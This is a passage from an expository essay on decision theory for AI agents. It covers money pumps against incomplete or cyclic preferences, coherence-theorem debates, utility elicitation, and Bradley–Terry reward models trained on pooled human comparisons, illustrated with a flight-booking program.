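Sceptics also object that an endless money pump can exploit even sensible preferences, so being exploitable doesn't show that an agent's preferences are defective. For example, a broker could hand over another dollar each time the agent accepts, but take everything back and charge a fee if the agent accepts forever. Accepting looks better at every step. Gustafsson replies that an agent that expected to accept every offer would foresee the loss and refuse the first, so sensible preferences can't require it to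 accept them all. The agent still has to give up some free money, because wherever it stops, it could have had one dollar more. Missing a gain is therefore weaker evidence of a defect than paying for something the agent already had.

### Trading across a gap

The booking program that serves a traveller and an employer has no preference cycle to exploit. It prefers the direct flight (D) to the same flight with a small fee (D−), and it has a preferential gap between the one-stop flight (S) and each of those options.

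Suppose the agent holds D and a broker offers S. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. The broker then offers D−, and the agent may accept again. If it does, it has its original flight back but has paid a fee, without ever making a trade it preferred not to make.

Nothing forces the program into this. If it tosses a fair coin at each offer, it ends up with D− only one time in four. The broker may be left with D after giving away S, in which case it has hardly exploited the program. But the broker can repeat the offers. Fees already paid lower the scores of both flights equally, so the gap between them stays the same and the program will keep paying from time to time for as long as the offers continue.

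Thornley proposes a rule that stops this, under which an agent never chooses an option it disprefers to one it has already turned down. The program turns down D when it swaps D for S. When the broker then offers D−, the rule forbids the trade, because the program prefers D to D−. Keeping S doesn't go against the program's preferences, since it has no preference between S and D−.

The same rule would also protect the cyclic agent, but only by making it act against one of its preferences. After swapping X for Y, the agent would have to refuse Z because it has turned down X and prefers X to Z, even though it also prefers Z to Y. Thornley shows that the rule never does this to an agent whose strict preferences are transitive, if the agent knows which offers are coming and reasons backwards. Such an agent gives up an option only if it can still reach something that is no worse.

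Without that knowledge, the rule can forbid every available option. Suppose the program swaps D for S, and the airline then unexpectedly cancels S, leaving a choice between D− and no trip. Both are worse than D, so the rule forbids both. A designer would have to add an exception for surprises, and a broker might then try to cause surprises to trigger it.

The rule also makes choices depend on history. Of two programs that both hold S, one that has turned down D will refuse D−, while one that never had the chance of D may accept it. Gustafsson objects to exactly this kind of dependence. He holds that only the options still open should affect a choice, and he uses that principle to build a stronger pump. The program starts with D, and the broker again makes each offer only after the program has refused the earlier ones:

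1. Pay the fee and keep D, and the broker leaves.
2. Pay the fee twice and keep D, and the broker leaves.
3. Swap D for S.
4. Swap D for S and pay the fee.

Gustafsson supposes that the program is cautious, meaning that it avoids any path that might end in something worse than it could have now and can't end in anything better. If it refused the third offer, it might accept the fourth and get S with a fee, so it takes S at the third. At the second offer, it may therefore pay the double fee or go on to S. Refusing the first offer could then lead to the double fee, and can't lead to anything better than paying the single fee. So the program pays the single fee at the first offer, for the flight it already holds.

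Thornley's rule blocks the scheme. If the program has refused the single fee, it won't pay the double one, and if it has refused S, it won't take S with a fee. It can safely refuse every offer. Gustafsson accepts that such a policy would block the pump if rationality required it, but argues that rationality doesn't. At the fourth offer, S without a fee is no longer available, and in his view an agent has no reason to care that it once was.

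That may be right about rationality, but it gives little reason to expect AI agents to lack gaps. An agent only needs a memory to follow Thornley's rule, and following it never requires the agent to give up something it prefers. The pumps for completeness therefore exploit agents that have gaps and also ignore their past choices. Designers can make an agent take its past choices into account without removing its gaps.

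### Paying to prevent one's own later choice

A different money pump exploits violations of independence, and it works on some people who make the Allais choices. In the earlier lottery with 100 tickets, L3 pays $2,500 on tickets 2–34, and L4 pays $2,400 on tickets 1–34. Suppose someone prefers L3 to L4, but also prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. These preferences violate independence, because L3 is a 34 per cent chance of getting the 33-in-34 gamble, L4 is a 34 per cent chance of getting the certain $2,400, and both otherwise pay nothing.

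Suppose this person holds L3, and a broker offers to go away for $1. If they refuse to pay, they will learn whether the drawn ticket is among the first 34, and if it is, the broker will offer them $2,400 for certain in exchange for their remaining chance. They know they would accept, so refusing to pay would turn L3 into L4. They prefer L3 minus a dollar to L4, so they pay. They could have kept L3 for nothing by refusing both offers.

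In Gustafsson's analysis, this version needs neither completeness nor transitivity, but it rules out only outright reversals. In these, someone prefers one option to another but reverses that preference when the same chance of something else is added to both. The expected utility theorem needs a stronger form of independence, and his argument for that form assumes completeness and transitivity.

A resolute person keeps the dollar by planning to refuse both offers. But if the ticket is among the first 34, they must then turn down a guaranteed $2,400 that they would rather have. Thornley's rule for gaps doesn't require agents to act against their preferences in this way. The agents in Thornley's shutdown proposal violate independence in the same pattern and would face the same choice between paying and sticking to a plan.

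An agent with incomplete preferences can have odd preferences between lotteries even if it obeys independence. Lederman (2023) proves in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that, given enough options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both standard independence and the principle that an agent who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

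The booking program shows how they clash. Suppose it can also book an overnight train, worth 0.6 to the traveller and 0.45 to the employer:

| Option | Traveller's utility | Employer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| One-stop flight | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Coin toss between the two flights | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Overnight train | 0.6 | 0.45 |

The program prefers the coin toss to the train, because both parties do, but it prefers neither flight to the train. A broker can therefore charge it a small fee to swap the train for the coin toss and then, whichever flight comes up, offer the train back. The program may accept and end up with the train again, minus the fee. Thornley's rule prevents this too, because the program has already turned down the chance to keep the train without paying a fee.

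Continuity is the only axiom for which Gustafsson finds just a near money pump. A program that puts avoiding "no trip" above everything else would pay $5 to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of it, even if the chance were a thousand times smaller. That looks fanatical, but each payment does reduce the chance of "no trip".

### The missing coherence theorem

AI researchers took up these arguments hoping to predict how advanced systems will behave. Omohundro claimed that any system without such vulnerabilities must act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, similarly argued that many theorems point towards expected utility, and that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility must be giving up something it values and getting nothing in return. People who argue this way call these results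 coherence theorems. Since a capable system presumably won't waste its resources, they conclude that it will look like an expected utility maximiser.

Thornley replies that no theorem shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker derive a representation from axioms, and none of them involves losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they concern beliefs. Suppose an agent gives rain a 60 per cent chance and no rain a 60 per cent chance as well. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, so it will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. This shows that the agent's probabilities should add up to one, but it has no bearing on whether the agent can rank D and S.

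The complete class theorem comes closest. A policy is dominated if another policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. By the theorem, a policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all the circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Yudkowsky answered that money pumps can supply the missing assumptions. He argued that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay to trade around the cycle, and that an agent with preferential gaps won't object to swaps that complete a circle. The first claim holds for agents that choose by their preferences at each step. The second relies on the pump from D to S to D−, but an agent that remembers what it has turned down will object to the last swap.

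A weaker theorem is easy to prove. Suppose an agent names a price for every swap, positive if it would pay and negative if it would need payment. Suppose also that the prices around any cycle of swaps never add up to more than zero. An agent that would pay to swap X for Y and Y for Z must then demand payment to swap Z for X, since otherwise the total would be positive. This rules out cyclic preferences, but requiring a price for every swap already assumes completeness.

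Thornley accepts that ordinary training may well produce agents that maximise expected utility, and that other agents could also be dangerous. The reply matters most to anyone who wants to deliberately build an agent with gaps in its preferences, because it removes one reason to think that such an agent must be incompetent.

### Would an agent gain by filling its gaps?

The AI researcher John Wentworth at first defended gaps in preferences. His *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes how an agent can work like a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. If the traveller and the employer can both block a swap, the program keeps whichever of D and S it already holds. No broker can pump it, because every swap it makes leaves both members at least as well off. A market of traders has the same property. Wentworth points out that we can still give preferred options higher numbers,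 but many numberings will fit. For example, D must be numbered above D−, but S can go anywhere.

Wentworth later changed his mind because of conversations with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs. Wentworth and David Lorell then argued that the members of such a committee would do better to sign a contract that removes its gaps.

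Suppose the program starts each request with a provisional booking, which is D− half the time and S half the time. If it holds D−, the airline offers S, and if it holds S, the airline offers D. The traveller vetoes the first swap and the employer vetoes the second, so nothing changes. If both give up their vetoes, every D− becomes S and every S becomes D. The program then books S as often as before, but D has replaced D−, which suits both members. There are four possible plans:

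| Plan | Final bookings | Traveller's average | Employer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Half D−, half S | 0.675 | 0.525 |
| Accept both swaps | Half S, half D | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Accept only S for D− | Always S | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Accept only D for S | Half D−, half D | 0.975 | 0.275 |

The contract replaces the first plan with the second. If the program started with S twice as often as with D−, the contract would need adjusting, because giving up all the vetoes would leave the program with S less often than before and the employer would be worse off. The members could prevent this by allowing the swap from S to D only half the time, at random.

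After signing, the program behaves as if it ranked D ≻ S ≻ D−. A weighted sum of the two utility functions gives the same ranking if the traveller's weight is between 5/11 and one half. Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank either against a third, which is the pattern that the small-improvement test detects. If they are right, only utility maximisers would have nothing to gain from a contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their model is simple. For example, if the members disagree about which offers are likely, they may find no terms that suit them both.

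Thornley's rule doesn't prevent the loss in this example when applied one flight at a time. A program that refuses S while holding D−, or refuses D while holding S, never picks anything worse than what it turned down. We see the loss only when we compare plans across both starting points.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a rule that does compare whole plans. The agent may pick any plan that is acceptable to it at the time, unless another such plan strictly dominated it earlier. In the example, it may pick any of the last three plans but not the first. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is invulnerable, meaning that its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never chooses to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The proofs cover decisions under both certainty and uncertainty. They don't require transitivity, only that no cycle of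 preferences contains a strict preference.

So incomplete preferences don't force an agent into dominated plans. The vetoes cause the loss in Wentworth and Lorell's example. The members can avoid it by planning together, and they don't need to agree on a complete ranking first.

But each of the three remaining plans matches a complete ranking. "Always S" suits an agent with S ≻ D ≻ D−, and the last plan suits one with D ≻ D− ≻ S. Petersen discusses the worry that the gaps in an incomplete agent's preferences will gradually disappear from its behaviour, and calls this trammelling. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling", so the agent in effect completes its preferences at the first step.

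Petersen answers that following one plan doesn't make the others unacceptable. A mule that can't compare hay with water may choose the hay at random and set off towards it. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay. For agents that don't know which options may turn up later, Petersen also proves limits on trammelling, in which an agent's choices come to imitate complete preferences. No trammelling occurs if no new options appear, and otherwise the number of mutually incomparable options limits it.

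The commenter has a point about prediction, because once the agent has picked a plan, an observer can forecast the rest of its behaviour with a single utility function. Before that, the observer can rule out only the dominated plan. This difference matters to a designer who wants the agent to remain willing to choose either way, but it hardly matters to someone who first observes the agent after it has chosen.

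### Will AI systems avoid exploitation?

The arguments so far concern whether an agent could be exploited if someone made it the right offers. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales expects developers, competition and AI systems themselves to remove some exploitable weaknesses, but not all.

A company board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences. This happens if Alice and Bob prefer plan 1 to plan 2, Bob and Carol prefer plan 2 to plan 3, and Carol and Alice prefer plan 3 to plan 1. Firms face strong competition and still let their boards vote, presumably because few people are in a position to exploit such a cycle or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

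A money pump requires an exploiter who knows the agent's preferences and controls the goods needed for the trades. Such an exploiter could often cheat the agent more simply, by lying to it or by knowing more about the market, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Making an agent consistent also takes effort that developers could use to make it better at its job, and computing expected utilities over detailed descriptions of the world quickly becomes infeasible. An AI system with cyclic preferences might not want a transitive successor, since the successor would sometimes pay for swaps that the original considers changes for the worse.

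Bales concludes that competition will push AI systems towards approximate consistency, mostly in situations that they meet often or that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This seems right for cycles. If a travel agent handles thousands of bookings a day and keeps paying fees to return to its first choice, brokers will seek it out and its owners will notice the bills. Competition puts much less pressure on agents to remove gaps in their preferences, since an agent can keep them and still avoid paying such fees. The pressure to satisfy independence depends on how often the agent can pay to restrict its own later choices, and those opportunities may be rare.

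Avoiding exploitation is also different from having a utility function, as a comparison of several agents shows:

| Agent | Can a money pump make it pay for what it already holds? | Does one utility function fit its preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Has a cycle and chooses by preference at each step | Yes | No |
| Has a cycle but sticks to a plan of refusing every offer | No | No |
| Has gaps and never picks anything worse than it has turned down | No | No |
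| Ranks the Allais lotteries without a cycle but violates independence | Yes, unless it is resolute | Yes, over lotteries, but not as expected utility |
| Maximises expected utility and plans ahead | No | Yes |

The answers in the last column depend on treating a direct flight as the same outcome however the agent came to book it. If utilities can be assigned to whole histories, a function can give 1 to every sequence of choices that the program with gaps allows and 0 to every other sequence, and the program maximises that function. The agent that paid $15 to get back to flight X also maximises a utility function, one that gives 1 to its own sequence of swaps and 0 to every other sequence. As Bales points out, any behaviour maximises some utility function of this kind, so knowing that one exists doesn't help us predict what the agent will do next.

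## Asking people questions to find their utilities

A designer who wants an agent to serve a particular person needs to know that person's utilities. The obvious way to find them is to ask, which decision theorists call preference elicitation. The interviewer decides which outcomes need utilities, chooses a type of question, updates the estimate after each answer, and stops when more answers wouldn't change the decision.

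The list of outcomes can often be short. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that an outcome's utility doesn't affect the decision if the outcome can't happen in the current situation. If no direct flight leaves that day, the booking program doesn't need to know how much the traveller would like one. Some relevant questions aren't worth asking either, because the answer would improve the decision too little to justify the trouble of getting it.

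### The standard gamble

The classic question type is the standard gamble, which comes from the construction behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The interviewer offers a choice between a third outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The third outcome's utility is above p if the person chooses it and below p if they choose the gamble.

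The earlier traveller had utilities of 1 for a direct flight (D), 0.7 for a one-stop flight (S) and 0 for no trip (N). The program doesn't know the 0.7, so it halves the remaining range with each question:

| Chance of D in the gamble | The traveller takes | u(S) is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | S | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | The gamble | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | S | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | S | 0.6875 and 0.75 |

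If the program has to choose between S and a waiting list with a 0.8 chance of D, it can stop after two answers, because S is then known to be worth at most 0.75 and the waiting list is worth 0.8. Seven answers would narrow u(S) to within a hundredth, but the program would make the same booking. If the waiting list had exactly a 0.7 chance of D, no number of answers would determine which to choose, but the two options would be equally good, so neither choice would lose any utility. A sensible stopping rule therefore depends on how much utility a mistake could lose, as well as on whether a mistake is possible.

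Real interviews are harder than this. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes the usual medical version, in which patients imagine a pill that cures their condition with probability p and otherwise kills them painlessly. Interviewers most often lower p a little at a time instead of halving, and the order of the questions affects the final number. People also make the most mistakes near the point of indifference, and halving brings the questions close to that point.

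There can also be too many outcomes to ask about. Chajewska and colleagues used a model of prenatal testing with 108 outcomes, each combining the type of test, the health of the fetus, miscarriage and other factors. Asking seven questions about each outcome would take over 700 questions. Clinicians had often avoided this by using one set of utilities for everybody, which led to a recommendation that all pregnant women over 35 have the test.

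### Asking only what could change the decision

Chajewska and colleagues start from a probability distribution over the patient's utilities, which they estimate from earlier patients. They then ask the question with the highest value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the decision.

Suppose the booking program considers every value of u(S) between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its average estimate is 0.5, so without asking anything it would choose the waiting list, worth 0.8. Under halving, it would first ask whether u(S) is above 0.5. A yes raises the average estimate to 0.75, which is still below 0.8, and a no lowers it. The program chooses the waiting list either way, so on its own this question is worth nothing. It would do better to ask whether u(S) is above 0.8. One time in five the answer is yes, and S is then worth 0.9 on average, so switching to it gains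 0.1. The value of the question is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and no other question about S is worth more.

Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best question about an outcome always tests a utility value at which two strategies tie, as S and the waiting list do at 0.8. In this small example, that question amounts to asking the traveller which option they want. The method becomes useful when a decision depends on many utilities and nobody could compare the strategies directly.

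They tested it on utilities an earlier study had recorded from 51 pregnant women. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the program needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and its recommendation fell short of the best one by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on the utility scale. The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average and cut the average shortfall to 0.015 or less. Some cases were much worse than average, including one shortfall of 0.28 under the looser threshold. The questions were also easier to answer than those in a halving interview, because they were on average 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference.

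This method makes good decisions on average if the new patient resembles the earlier ones. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on that assumption. The regret of a decision is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best decision. Their program keeps only upper and lower bounds on each utility, calculates the largest regret each decision could have within those bounds, and recommends the decision with the smallest maximum.

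Before any questions, u(S) could be anything from 0 to 1. Booking S could leave the traveller as much as 0.8 worse off than joining the waiting list, and joining the waiting list could leave them as much as 0.2 worse off than booking S. These are the largest regrets for the two options, and the program recommends the waiting list because its largest regret is smaller. When the traveller chooses S over an even chance of D, the largest regret for S falls to 0.3, and for the waiting list it stays at 0.2. When they then choose a 0.75 chance of D over S, the largest regret for the waiting list falls to zero.

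Choosing the questions is harder. One cautious rule is to pick the question whose less helpful answer would most reduce the guaranteed limit on regret. In Wang and Boutilier's simulations, this rule got stuck after at most five questions because every remaining question had an answer that would leave the limit unchanged. Weighting each answer by its probability worked much better. In simulated auctions for three goods, this brought the average limit below 0.1 within 20 questions, by which point the actual regret was close to zero.

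Wang and Boutilier also simulated travellers flying from Toronto to San Francisco, with 20 flights to choose from and 64 outcomes that combined delays, missed connections, travel time and lost hotel rooms. When the travellers' utilities were clustered and the program started with a rough estimate of where the clusters were, it found the best flight within four questions every time. If that estimate were wrong, the program would need more questions, but its guarantee would still hold. A wrong answer from a traveller would invalidate the guarantee, because the program treats every answer as a hard limit and can permanently exclude the traveller's true utility. Wang and Boutilier left noisy answers to later work.

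Recent systems use the same approach with language models. In *GUIDE* (2026), a language model helps write the questions, which can ask for a comparison, a rule or a free-text answer. The program then picks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about how the user ranks the options. *VISTA* (2026) selects survey questions by how much they should reveal about the answers it has to predict, and stops when the expected information from the best remaining question is only a small fraction of that from the first. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) scores questions by what they reveal about a hidden description of the user.

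The best question to ask depends on what the system is trying to learn. For the booking program, the most informative question about u(S) itself is the one at 0.5, since both answers are equally likely, but that question was worthless for the decision. A program that tries to learn how S ranks against the waiting list, as *GUIDE* would, asks the question at 0.8 instead.

### Comparisons with noise

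Most people find it much easier to say which of two things they prefer than to weigh gambles. A single comparison gives only an order, but people don't always answer the same way, and how often they choose each option gives more information. These frequencies are used in random utility models, where each option has a hidden score r and chance disturbs every comparison.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone added normally distributed noise to each score. If the noise has standard deviation 1, then

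P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The Bradley–Terry model uses a formula that is easier to compute with:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that A beats B are e raised to the difference in their scores, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C just as often, the odds are 7/3 for each pair, and the odds that A beats C are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9. That is a probability of 49/58, or about 84 per cent. Thurstone's formula gives 85 per cent.

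These are predictions about comparisons nobody has made yet, and they can be badly wrong even when people's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose travellers choose a direct flight over a one-stop flight 60 per cent of the time. Adding a small fee to the direct flight hardly matters to them, so they still choose it over the one-stop flight 59 per cent of the time. From those two figures, Bradley–Terry predicts that only 51 per cent would choose the direct flight without the fee over the same flight with it, when in reality nearly everyone would.

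*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of options. When they don't, the fitted scores can reverse the ranking people would give if they paid full attention. Even when the condition holds, the scores may not reflect people's utilities, because a habit of picking the shorter or more familiar-looking answer also fits Bradley–Terry scores.

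The scores also differ from the utilities that the standard gamble measures. A large difference in scores means that people consistently choose one option over the other, which may be because the choice is easy, not because much depends on it. For example, almost nobody would pay a pointless $1 fee, even if the dollar matters less to them than their choice of flight.

### Reward models

Companies that train language models collect comparisons on a large scale. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. An engineer then trains a neural network, the reward model, to give each response a score, by adjusting it to reduce

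−log P(chosen response over rejected response),

with P from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Because the network reads the text, it can also score responses that no annotator has seen.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. A score of 5 for a poem and 3 for an answer to a tax question doesn't mean annotators liked the poem more.

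### Pooling many people's answers

The comparisons usually come from many annotators, and the standard method treats them as if they all came from one person. But the annotators' majority preferences can form a cycle, like those of the company board voting on three plans. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people split equally between the rankings A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. By symmetry, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when the majorities contain no cycle.

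It is harder to say how often cycles occur. In simulations with three responses, Liu and colleagues found that about 6 per cent of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce a cycle. They also proved that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, assuming that people draw their rankings at random and that no response is overwhelmingly better than the others. A cycle is therefore unsurprising among many responses of similar quality, and a reward model could still get the vast majority of pairs right. A cycle among poor responses also does no harm if everyone agrees that another response is better than all of them.

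Pooling people's answers can distort the scores even when there is no cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is answering. The paper proves that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning against the others.

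This rule can favour an option that most people reject. Suppose 60 per cent of employees rank the direct flight first, then the one-stop flight, then the one-stop flight with a small fee. The other 40 per cent rank the one-stop flight first, then the one-stop flight with the fee, then the direct flight.

| Option | Chance of winning against each of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 |
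| One-stop flight | 0.4 and 1.0 | 0.7 |
| One-stop flight with a fee | 0.4 and 0.0 | 0.2 |

The one-stop flight gets the highest score because it always beats an inferior copy of itself. The fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of employees would choose it over the direct flight, but only 40 per cent would. The direct flight would have won if the designer had left out the copy. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie, since they can help their favourite by ranking its main rival last.

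Comparisons don't measure how much people care, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20 per cent. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but four in five comparisons favour answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

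Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pairwise comparisons alone, even with unlimited numbers of them. Pairwise comparisons also don't reveal what groups the population contains. If half the annotators hold the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C and half hold the reverse, every pair splits evenly. The same happens in a different population where half hold B ≻ A ≻ C and half hold its reverse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports that researchers need rankings of three or more responses to tell such populations apart.

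### Replacing the single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context matters. They tested this on a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels for which was which. They then checked how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

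| Type of reward model | Trained on | Scores the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, using its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each response by the bottom one per cent of its distribution did better than the ordinary score, but judging it by the average did worse. Using the bottom one per cent penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. That suits safety, but it could be a poor rule for the admissions chatbot, because people also disagree about the Pell Grant information.

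Such distributions are hard to check against comparisons alone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that comparisons don't determine both an average and a spread for each response, and adds coarse quality labels to determine both. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests its distributions against responses that several people had rated, and reports a closer match than a single score or one general distribution could give.

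If the designer knows who gave each answer, the model can fit each person separately. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few basic reward functions and a set of weights for each annotator. In the travel example, one function might measure comfort and another cost, and each employee's score would be a different mixture of the two. Many datasets don't record who gave each answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that even finding the single best policy for a mixed population may require this information.

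Other researchers keep the pooled comparisons but drop transitivity. The General Preference Model (described in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) represents each response by a list of coordinates instead of one number. In its simplest form, responses are points on a circle, and each one beats those less than half a turn behind it. Three evenly spaced points then form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an ordinary Bradley–Terry score to the model, so that one response can beat everything in a cycle.

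The gains so far are small. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly asks reward models to pick the best of four responses, Huang and colleagues' combined model raised average accuracy from 55.9 to 57.6 per cent with a small language model, and from 70.1 to 71.0 per cent with a larger one. The benchmark may understate the benefit, because it gives little credit for getting cycles right. But the small gains also suggest that cycles aren't the main problem with ordinary reward models.

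If no single score is adequate, the language model needs some other training target. Nash learning from human feedback trains it to win at least half of all comparisons against any rival. With the three-way cycle above, it would give each answer a third of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) divides the best average utility a model could achieve by the average utility each training method achieves, and finds how large this ratio can get in the worst case. For Nash learning it is about β/2, where β measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. For standard methods it is at least about β, and once training includes the penalty for drifting from the original model, it can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs people compare. These worst-case ratios don't measure how much typical users lose.

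### Letting a language model answer for the person

Some recent agents ask a language model instead of interviewing the user. The user describes what they want in a sentence or two, and the language model estimates how much the user would pay for each option. This saves the user effort, but the resulting utilities are useful to the agent only if the estimates are consistent with each other.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether they do. The researchers, mostly at Cornell University, wrote nine descriptions of users, such as one that begins "Keeping the fare low is my main priority." They then put two types of question to six language models:

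- An item question asks for the most the user would pay for one item, with no price given.
- An offer-pair question gives two items with prices, and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

Suppose a language model's answers to item questions are $400 for a direct flight and $300 for a one-stop flight, and the airline charges $350 and $200. The direct flight is then worth $50 more than its price, and the one-stop flight $100 more. So the answer to the offer-pair question should be that the one-stop flight could cost $50 more. Ford and colleagues checked 48 pairs in this way for each language model. They also checked 96 paths, in which the answer for offers A and B should equal the answer for A and C plus the answer for C and B.

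The researchers asked each language model 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked each question 15 times, in separate conversations, to distinguish random variation from lasting disagreement. For each description, they also found the dollar values that best fitted all the answers, letting each item's value vary freely, and measured the typical remaining error. The table lists that error for each domain (in monthly rent for apartments), followed by the number of checks that failed by more than chance variation would explain.

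| Language model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Failed paths (of 96) | Failed pairs (of 48) | Opposite choices (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 | $38 | $109 | 66 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 | $48 | $104 | 51 | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 | $52 | $106 | 37 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 | $74 | $128 | 38 | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 | $142 | $198 | 53 | 42 | 5 |
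| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 | $65 | $247 | 6 | 20 | 1 |

The errors are 2 to 6 per cent of typical prices for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Five of the language models were inconsistent for all nine descriptions, and Qwen for four. Qwen's errors were among the largest, but its counts are low because its answers varied so much from one conversation to the next that fewer errors stood out from the noise. The last column counts the pairs for which the two types of question clearly favoured different offers, so the wording of the question would decide what the agent bought.

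The answers were less consistent over longer paths. In a separate test, Ford and colleagues split a single change, such as a longer flight, into ever smaller steps. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps grew from 8 per cent of the price with two steps to 36 per cent with sixteen. For the other five models, the final gap was between 10 and 17 per cent.

All these checks assume that utility is linear in money, so that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price. A consistent person can fail them if their utility isn't linear. For example, suppose a traveller has $900, and their utility is the quality of the room plus the square root of the money they have left. A basic room has quality 2 and a good one has quality 10. The traveller would pay up to $116 for the basic room and up to $500 for the good one, a difference of $384. If the basic room costs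 $59, the linear model predicts that they would be indifferent between the two rooms when the good one costs $443. They would actually be indifferent at $459, because money matters less to them when they have more of it left.

So the results rule out only a single utility function of this linear kind, although the paper's abstract concludes that they rule out any utility function. The linearity assumption is weakest for the hotels, where prices ran from $100 to $1,000 a night, and this may explain part of the large errors there. This explanation is less convincing for the flights, which cost a few hundred dollars and still produced 12 of the 19 opposite choices.

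Consistency also doesn't make the answers accurate. A language model that valued every flight at $300, and always answered offer-pair questions with the difference in price, would pass every check while ignoring what the user had said. Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, so we don't know which type of question comes closer to what users want, or whether people would be any more consistent. They recommend checking a language model's judgements against real human ones where possible. A booking agent could limit these checks by putting both types of question to the language model and asking the traveller only when the answers lead to different bookings.

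## Inferring utilities from observed behaviour

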